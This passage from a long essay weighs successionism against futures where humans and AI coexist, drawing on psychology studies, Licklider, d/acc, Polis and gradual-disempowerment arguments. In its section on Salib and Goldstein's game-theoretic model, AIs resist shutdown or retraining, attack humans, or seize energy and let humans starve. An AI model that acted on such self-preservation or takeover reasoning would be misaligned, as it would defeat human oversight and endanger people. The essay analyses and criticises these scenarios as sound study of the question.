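Some people also seem to have found the argument itself persuasive. *AI is not your tool or slave. It is your successor* (Shapiro, 2026) describes a view that Shapiro used to hold and now rejects. Shapiro still calls the arguments for it compelling and doesn't accept the usual response that its supporters are delusional or mentally ill. A successionist who is relieved, lonely or eager to shock might still be right, so answering Shiller means finding the weak premise in his argument.

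### What psychologists have measured

Psychologists have studied several attitudes that might be related. Michael Bang Petersen, Mathias Osmundsen and Kevin Arceneaux developed a questionnaire to measure what they call the "need for chaos". In their early American surveys, 24 per cent of people agreed that society should be burned to the ground, and 40 per cent agreed that we can't fix our social institutions and need to tear them down and start over. In eight American studies published in 2023, people with high scores were more willing to share hostile political rumours, even after the researchers allowed for party loyalty. The researchers think the need arises when people who crave status feel that society denies it to them.

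One item on the questionnaire is about fantasies of a natural disaster that kills most of humanity so that a small group can start again. The biologist in New York also expected a select few to survive, but a successionist doesn't need any survivors. The theory also seems to fit the terrorists who call themselves accelerationists better than it fits AI researchers, who are well paid and widely admired.

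Expecting the end of the world is common. In 2022 the Pew Research Center found that 39 per cent of American adults believed humanity was living in the end times. Matthew Billet and colleagues later asked more than 3,000 people in the United States and Canada how soon the end would come, who or what would cause it, how much control they had over it, and whether it would be good or bad. Those who thought humans would cause it tended to see global dangers as more serious and to support stronger action against them. People can therefore expect the end without wanting it, and expecting it can be a reason to try to prevent it.

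In *The Psychology of Existential Risk* (2019), Stefan Schubert, Lucius Caviola and Nadira Faber came closest to testing whether people approve of human extinction. They asked people to compare no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80 per cent of humanity, and one that kills everyone. Most people ranked them in that order, from best to worst. The philosopher Derek Parfit had argued about a similar case that the last step is by far the worst, because only complete extinction prevents all future generations from existing. Only 23 per cent of participants thought the step from 80 per cent to everyone was worse than the step from nobody to 80 per cent.

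The answers changed with the details. When the victims were zebras, 44 per cent thought the last step was worse, and when the catastrophe sterilized people instead of killing them, 47 per cent did. About half thought so after the researchers reminded them to consider the long-term consequences. The figure rose to roughly three-quarters when the survivors' descendants would live in a world better than ours in every way. Most people seem to think of extinction mainly as a huge number of deaths, and to consider the lost future only when something prompts them to.

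None of these researchers recruited accelerationists, so applying their results to Faggella's guests involves some guesswork. But researchers could easily adapt Schubert and colleagues' experiment by telling half the participants that conscious, happy machines would enjoy the better world after humans were gone. If far fewer of them then thought the last step was the worst, this would suggest that many of them care more about the future being good than about humans being in it.

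## Futures in which humans and machines cooperate

Some writers on AI consider only futures in which humanity ends or is subjugated. Others describe futures in which people and machines both have a place, and they tend to use "cooperation" for four different arrangements.

A doctor who reads a scan on a computer is using it as a tool, since she decides what to look for. The relationship becomes symbiosis if the computer suggests diagnoses she wouldn't have thought of and she rejects the ones that don't fit her patient, because each supplies what the other lacks. If she has the computer implanted in her brain and can no longer tell which thoughts are hers, the two have merged. If an AI instead owns a rival hospital, the doctor and the AI coexist as separate parties with separate interests.

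AI used as a tool may serve a bad owner. A symbiosis between humans and machines may end when one partner no longer needs the other. People who merge with machines may not survive as themselves. Coexistence requires something to stop the stronger party from taking everything.

### Licklider's partnership

In *Man-Computer Symbiosis*, the American psychologist Licklider (1960) took his model from the fig tree. Only one kind of insect can pollinate the tree, and that insect's larvae feed inside it, so neither can reproduce without the other. Licklider thought no machine of his time had such a relationship with people. Most merely extended a human arm or eye. In some automated systems, the remaining operators instead assisted the machines by doing whatever the engineers had failed to automate.

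In the spring and summer of 1957, Licklider recorded what he did during working hours. About 85 per cent of his "thinking" time went on getting into a position to think. He once needed to compare six experiments on how well people understand speech through noise, but each experimenter had measured the noise differently. He spent several hours converting the figures, after which he saw the answer in a few seconds. If a computer had done all his preparation instantly, he could have done nearly seven times as much thinking in a day. Licklider admitted that one person studying himself was an inadequate sample.

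He proposed that people set the goals, form hypotheses, judge the results and deal with very unlikely events. Computers would search, calculate, plot graphs and test models, and they would answer quickly enough for a person to work by trial and error.

Licklider didn't expect the partnership to last forever. He conceded that machines would probably do most thinking in the distant future, and wrote that people would set the goals "at least in the early years". A study group for the US Air Force had estimated that machines wouldn't be able to do much militarily significant thinking alone until 1980. That left about five years to develop the partnership and 15 to use it, though he added that the 15 might be 10 or 500. *Licklider 1960* (2023), a set of notes by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, observes that the programs Licklider cited as signs of rapid progress turned out not to be. The partnership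 therefore lasted much longer than the Air Force group expected.

In chess, cooperation between humans and machines has already more or less ended. In 2005 two amateurs with three ordinary computers won a tournament against grandmasters who also had computers, but today's programs are so strong that a human partner adds little. Language models now also form hypotheses, a task Licklider reserved for people. Setting goals is different because it depends on authority as well as ability. A patient can decide whether to have an operation even if the surgeon knows far more about it. People could keep that role after losing all the others, but they would have to arrange to keep it, since the machines would be able to work without them.

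### Cyborgs and merged minds

Donna Haraway, an American historian of science, published her "Cyborg Manifesto" in 1985. A cyborg is part organism and part machine, and Haraway thought that people in industrial societies were already cyborgs. She argued that the boundaries between human and animal, and between organism and machine, had broken down. She thought feminists should enjoy the confusion and take responsibility for where people draw the new boundaries. She admitted that the cyborg originated in militarism and capitalism, but hoped it would not serve them.

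Land also wrote about cyborgs, but as a stage on the way to the end of humanity, whereas Haraway's cyborg is still somebody who can have interests and take part in politics. If a diabetic had an insulin pump, Haraway might ask who owns the patents, who assembled the chips and for what wage, and whether the patient may repair the software. Land might see the pump as one more place where technocapital has entered the body.

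Many academics have since developed Haraway's side of this disagreement as critical posthumanism. *Eleven Takes on Critical Posthumanism* (2026) dismisses as "facile" the popular idea that people used to be human and are now turning into posthumans who will replace humans.

Some technologists are drawn to merging with machines as a way to survive. According to Torres, Sam Altman argues that this is the only way people can get through the arrival of superintelligence. Altman has also signed up with the company Nectome to have his brain digitized if he dies too soon.

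Competition could eventually push people who merge with machines to give up their biological brains. If the artificial part of a mind finishes a thought in a millionth of a second and then waits a tenth of a second for the brain to approve it, the brain causes almost all the delay, and a rival without a biological brain would be far faster. Merged people would therefore have little reason to keep the human part unless they value it for its own sake or a law protects them from such rivals.

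### Speeding up defence

Vitalik Buterin set out d/acc in his essay "My techno-optimism" in November 2023, six weeks after Andreessen's manifesto. He agreed with Andreessen that technology has done enormous good and that delaying it usually leads to deaths. But he thought the direction of progress matters as well as its speed, and that progress won't go in the right direction if left to markets alone. The "d" can stand for defence, decentralization, democracy or differential development.

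Buterin argues that people are freer where defence is easier than attack. Switzerland's mountains, for example, helped small communities govern themselves among larger powers. Where attack is easy, people must either live with the attacks or accept a central authority strong enough to watch everyone. He therefore wants to speed up work on vaccines, air filters, early detection of disease, software mathematically proven free of certain flaws, and local power sources such as solar panels. He also includes tools that help people judge what they read, such as the notes X users attach to misleading posts.

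An epidemic shows why the balance matters. If each infected person infects three others, the tenth round of infection produces about 59,000 new cases. If filters and quick tests block 70 per cent of transmissions, each person infects 0.9 others on average and the outbreak dies out, without any government having to inspect every laboratory in the world.

Some technologies can be used for both attack and defense. A program that finds flaws in a hospital's software helps whoever runs it first, whether that is the hospital's engineers or blackmailers. Air filters, meanwhile, offer little protection against a superintelligence that can outthink the people who installed them. Buterin's 2023 essay suggested that brain implants and other enhancements might keep people in charge of such systems, so d/acc partly relies on merging humans with machines.

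His next version, "d/acc: one year later" (January 2025), addressed the objection that AI might arrive before the defences were ready. He proposed making the users, sellers and developers of AI legally liable for harm. If that wasn't enough, he wanted governments to be able to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 per cent for a year or two. Large AI computers would contain a chip that needed weekly signatures from several international bodies. The signatures would authorize every such computer or none, so nobody could use them to favour an ally. This is a surprisingly centralized remedy for a believer in decentralization, and Buterin presented it as a last resort. In a July 2025 reply to the scenario *AI 2027*, he returned to defence, arguing that the scenario gives its superintelligence miraculous technology while leaving everyone else's biological and computer security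 much as it is now.

Buterin also sides firmly with people, whom he calls "the brightest star". In *Note about this project's genesis*, a group that studies d/acc finds this hard to reconcile with its own wish to include every kind of being that reproduces information. The group responds that varied ecosystems are good for humans too. That is true of forests and bees, but an AI that copies itself could fit the group's broader principle and still be bad for us. Decentralization alone would not make a future humane, since a world could contain thousands of independent AIs and no people.

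### Shared steering

*Plurality* (2024), by the economist E. Glen Weyl, Taiwan's former digital minister Audrey Tang and many volunteers, is about how people who disagree can steer technology together. They count Licklider among their forerunners. They reject both rule by expert machines and the hope that markets and cryptography can make politics unnecessary.

Their best-known example is Taiwan's dispute over Uber in 2015. The government invited drivers, passengers and everyone else to use Polis, a website where people write short statements and vote on one another's. Nobody can reply to a statement, which removes most of the reward for insults. The site's software groups people who vote alike and then looks for statements that several groups support.

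Suppose 800 passengers and 200 taxi drivers take part. One statement has the support of 90 per cent of the passengers and 10 per cent of the drivers, or 74 per cent overall. Another has the support of 70 per cent of each group. A majority vote ranks the first statement higher, but Polis highlights the second, which gives a government a better chance of a settlement. In Taiwan, people on both sides agreed on matters such as insurance and proper licences for drivers, and the government used these points in new rules that let app-based taxis operate legally.

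In 2024 Taiwan tried something similar with fraudulent online advertisements, many of which used AI to imitate celebrities. Officials sent text messages to 200,000 randomly chosen numbers, and about 450 people discussed the problem in small online groups. Parliament passed a law against such advertisements a few months later.

Unlike Srnicek and Williams, Weyl and Tang supply a procedure, which makes it much easier to tell whether anyone consulted the public. But the results aren't binding, so the procedure works only when a government wants to listen. As chatbots improve, organizers must also check that each participant is a person. And because the machines in these examples are tools that help people find agreement, Polis doesn't show how to live with an AI that has aims of its own.

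### Contracts with machines

*AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) addresses that case. Salib teaches law and Goldstein teaches philosophy. They assume that companies will build AIs that are roughly as capable as people, think strategically, and have goals that partly conflict with ours. Under current law, an AI is property. Its owner has a strong reason to shut down or retrain a model with the wrong goals, and the model has a strong reason to prevent this. Salib and Goldstein count all these actions by either side as attacks and assign invented payoffs to them. The first number in each pair is the payoff to humans and the second is the payoff to AIs.

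| | AIs attack | AIs leave humans alone |
|---|---|---|
| **Humans attack** | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
| **Humans leave AIs alone** | 0, 5,000 | 3,000, 3,000 |

If the AIs attack, humans get a payoff of 1,000 by attacking and nothing by holding back. If the AIs don't attack, humans still do better by attacking, with 5,000 instead of 3,000. The AIs face the same choice, so both sides attack and get 1,000, although both would prefer peace. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Threatening the AIs with punishment doesn't help, because they already expect people to switch them off.

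A treaty promising peace wouldn't help either, since the winner of a war would control the courts. Salib and Goldstein instead want AIs to be able to make ordinary contracts, own property and sue for damage, as corporations can. For example, an AI might design a vaccine in return for computing time. Both sides would gain, and a court could enforce a bargain of that size.

In Salib and Goldstein's model, each round of trade is worth 3 to each side. After 1,667 rounds each side has earned 5,001, more than the 5,000 it would gain from a successful attack, so neither gains by attacking a partner who intends to go on trading. The two sides could still attack each other if each expects the other to attack. Salib and Goldstein hope that granting the rights would itself signal that humans mean to cooperate.

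They leave out discounting, the tendency to value a later gain less than an immediate one, and say that including it would simply mean more rounds, which is not always true. If each round is worth 0.1 per cent less than the one before, an endless series of trades never adds up to more than 3,000, and attacking is better however long the game lasts. Similarly, an AI that expects people to have nothing left to sell after another 1,000 rounds expects only 3,000 from trade, so it has reason to attack now.

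Evidence from human conflicts gives the proposal some support. Salib and Goldstein cite a study which found that Indian cities with a history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have less religious violence today. In a randomized experiment, Israelis who were given Israeli and Palestinian shares to trade became more likely to vote for peace. But Britain and Germany were major trading partners when they went to war in 1914. The people in all these cases also had roughly equal abilities and could not copy themselves.

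Salib and Goldstein take the last difference seriously. They would deny AIs any right to copy themselves freely, improve themselves or keep their workings private, because each of these rights could quickly upset the balance of power. They leave open whether AIs should vote. Their proposal is therefore much more limited than handing decisions over to AIs. It depends only on whether AIs respond to incentives, not on whether they are conscious.

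Peace could still leave humans with little. In another of their examples, war destroys a fifth of all resources and each side has an even chance of winning, so each expects 40 per cent from fighting and should accept any peaceful division that gives it more. If the AIs' chance of winning were 90 per cent, they would expect 72 per cent from a war and humans only 8. Both sides would still have reason to prefer peace, but humans might have to settle for little more than 8 per cent.

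*From Conflict to Coexistence*, a forum post about the proposal, notes that almost nobody else has formally modelled conflict between humans and advanced AI. Salib and Goldstein have shown that enforceable trade can make peace rational. Whether it would do so in practice depends largely on how long people have something to sell that AIs want to buy.

### Why would anyone keep us?

Torres divides Silicon Valley's ambitions into two steps, first creating or becoming posthumans and then letting them replace humanity. Supporters of coexistence accept the first step but reject the second. Torres replies that humans in a posthuman world would be economically, scientifically and politically obsolete, yet would still use resources that posthumans with "Jupiter-sized minds" could put to other purposes. Torres therefore expects humans to disappear soon after posthumans arrive.

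In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) describe a similar fear, but their scenario doesn't require posthumans, a war or disobedient AI. They argue that economies, states and cultures have served people tolerably well mainly because they needed people. Workers receive about 60 per cent of American national income, and consumers account for about 70 per cent of spending, so companies have to please them. Governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials. Even harmful ideologies have needed enough living believers to spread them.

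AI could remove each of these needs. A company that insists on human managers loses business to one that doesn't. A government that taxes AI companies instead of wages has less reason to educate its citizens or listen to them, much as some oil states can ignore theirs. And because AI companies can spend their profits on lobbying and advertising, people's losses in one area make it harder for them to resist losses in the others.

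Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In relative disempowerment, people live comfortably, perhaps better than now, but nearly all economic activity serves purposes they neither choose nor understand. In absolute disempowerment, people can't obtain necessities. Either outcome could occur even if every AI faithfully followed its instructions, because those instructions would come from companies and governments under pressure to leave people out.

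### When trade doesn't pay for food

The usual economic reply is comparative advantage. In an example from Salib and Goldstein, a tax lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour could do her own tax return in half an hour, but would lose $500 in earnings. She is better off paying an accountant $300, even though the accountant takes twice as long. Similarly, an AI that was better than us at everything might still pay people to look after its computers, so it could spend its time on more valuable work.

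Suppose a robot can produce 1,000 designs or make 100 repairs in a day, while a woman can produce one design or make ten repairs. The robot gives up ten designs for each repair it makes, so her ten repairs are worth up to 100 designs to its owner. Hiring her at a wage worth 60 designs would benefit both her and the owner. This shows that trade can continue, but it doesn't show that people could live on what they earn.

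Now suppose that growing her daily food takes land and energy that could run the robot for a fifth of a day. The farmer can get 200 designs for those resources, so the food costs 200 designs. The woman can't earn more than 100, so she starves even though she has a comparative advantage and a willing employer.

Better technology may not help her. If robots become ten times better at design, the most she can earn rises to 1,000 designs, but her food costs 2,000. If they then become ten times better at repairs too, her maximum wage falls back to 100. She can live on her wages only if she does at least as much work as a robot could do with the resources she consumes.

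Something like this happened to horses. The number of horses and mules in the United States fell from about 26 million around 1915 to about 3 million in 1960. Horses could still pull carts, but their work was no longer worth the cost of feeding them.

Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that an AI short of energy would have an incentive to seize the power supply and "let humans starve in the dark". If chips were the scarce resource instead, feeding people would take little of what the AI needed, and people might become rich. They suggest that a powerful AI could end the energy shortage by inventing fusion reactors. That is possible, but people's wages would then depend on which resource ran short.

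### What could protect people

Unlike horses, people own property. If the woman in the example owned one of the original robots, she could rent it out for about 1,000 designs a day, enough to feed five people. Property matters more than wages in such an economy, but most people own little that would earn an income. A government would have to give them shares in AI companies or pay them from taxes on those companies.

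Kulveit and colleagues warn that this only shifts the burden, because people who live on payments from the state depend on its goodwill just when it no longer needs their work. Norway is a partial counterexample. It has earned vast sums from oil since the 1970s, saved most of them in a public fund, and stayed democratic. But it had strong democratic institutions before it found the oil, and its government still needs Norwegians to teach, nurse and collect the taxes. Societies should therefore probably set up the institutions while people still have bargaining power.

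In *Why do we need social singularity?*, the Czech philosopher Jedlička (2026) objects that forecasts of gradual disempowerment include only positive feedback. In these forecasts, people lose their jobs and influence, and hardly anyone fights back. Jedlička expects strikes, new political movements, countries that adopt AI at very different speeds, and reactance, the urge to resist when one's freedom seems threatened. He thinks the expectation of advanced AI could cause a sudden social upheaval, a "social singularity", before the technology arrives. He also borrows the historian Alex Roland's image of technology opening a door that people decide whether to walk through.

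This is a fair criticism of any forecast that presents decline as smooth. It offers limited reassurance, though, because upheaval can end badly and past resistance relied heavily on people's usefulness, as when workers could stop the factories or conscripts could refuse to fire. This kind of negative feedback weakens as machines take over those jobs, so it would have to work early.

Torres also overlooks moral concern. Societies look after people with advanced dementia, who do no work and need expensive care, and nobody expects this to stop because they are not useful. Torres could answer that we care for them because they are our parents and because we may end up in the same condition, whereas posthumans would never become human again. But moral concern sometimes extends beyond family and self-interest. Europeans spent centuries exterminating wolves and now pass laws to protect them. Posthumans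 who valued us could be generous without giving up much, especially if most of them lived away from the Earth.

So Torres goes too far in calling coexistence "totally implausible", but is right that usefulness won't protect people for long. Goodwill might protect them for longer, though the wolves' history shows how late it can arrive. Posthumans who felt it would also have to restrain those who didn't, which again requires laws and someone able to enforce them.

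A more direct protection is to limit what people build. O'Neill and colleagues recommend AI that works as a tool and increases people's independence, rather than agents that pursue goals on their own. They want to treat AI as a commons, a resource that its users own and govern together. They also want to replace optimizing with satisficing, which means stopping when a result is good enough. A system told to grow enough wheat for a town can stop when the barns are full, while one told to grow as much as possible can always use more land.

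They also propose caps on resources. In the example of the robot and the repairer, a law that reserved enough farmland and energy for food would lower food prices, whatever robots could do with those resources, but the economy would produce fewer designs. Kulveit and colleagues also suggest limits, but expect them to be mostly stopgaps, because companies will work harder to get round a rule the more profit it prevents. Countries that restrain AI might also fall behind those that don't. Kulveit and colleagues admit that nobody has a plausible plan for stopping the whole process. A stopgap may still be worth having if people use the time to agree on something better.

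### Which humanism?

These protections keep people alive and give them some say over the future, but don't settle what people should want to become. In his encyclical *Magnifica Humanitas* (2026), Pope Leo XIV writes of "the pressing duty to remain profoundly human" when AI brings new kinds of dehumanization. Sigal Samuel, in Vox, treats this as an example of a common response, which is to accept technology that cures disease but reject attempts to augment the species.

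That line is hard to draw. A vaccine gives a healthy child an immunity that no child is born with, so it prevents disease by augmenting the body. Samuel herself objects that being human has never meant one fixed thing. Farming changed our diet and with it the shape of our jaws, and algorithms are now changing what we pay attention to. She wants a new humanism that can help us decide whether to welcome changes such as brain implants and edited genes that later generations would inherit. She thinks the successionists have gained support partly because they offer an answer to this question and classical humanists don't.

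Despite Samuel's criticism, the Pope's position has an advantage, because human dignity as he understands it doesn't depend on what anyone can do and so can't become obsolete. A humanism that welcomes change needs some equally firm protection for people who decline to change.

In *What's driving transhumanism to become more popular these days?*, Shannon Vallor calls for a new humanism. She criticizes the old one for idealizing a supposedly self-sufficient, rational individual and placing that individual above the networks of care that hold communities together. She says assumptions about sex and race shaped this ideal. If depending on others is a normal part of being human, then babies, the very old and people without implants are all fully human. Her view suggests judging an enhancement by whether it leaves people better or worse able to look after one another.

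Other writers start from who gets to decide how AI is developed and used. *The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) compares Andreessen's manifesto with texts from two research institutes. One institute warns of extinction, while the other, the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), concentrates on present harms such as surveillance and exploitation. DAIR wants to develop technology together with the communities it affects, and to let them refuse a system even if it would work. Oldenburg and Papyshev criticize all three camps for tending to treat AI's course as more fixed than it is.

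It is easy to let a village refuse cameras in its streets, but much harder to give a right of refusal to someone who doesn't want superintelligence to exist, because any one company that builds it decides for everyone. Samuel's question about what our species should become raises the same difficulty whenever a change can be inherited or can't be reversed. Genes chosen for future generations, unlike an implant, can't be taken out by the people who inherit them.
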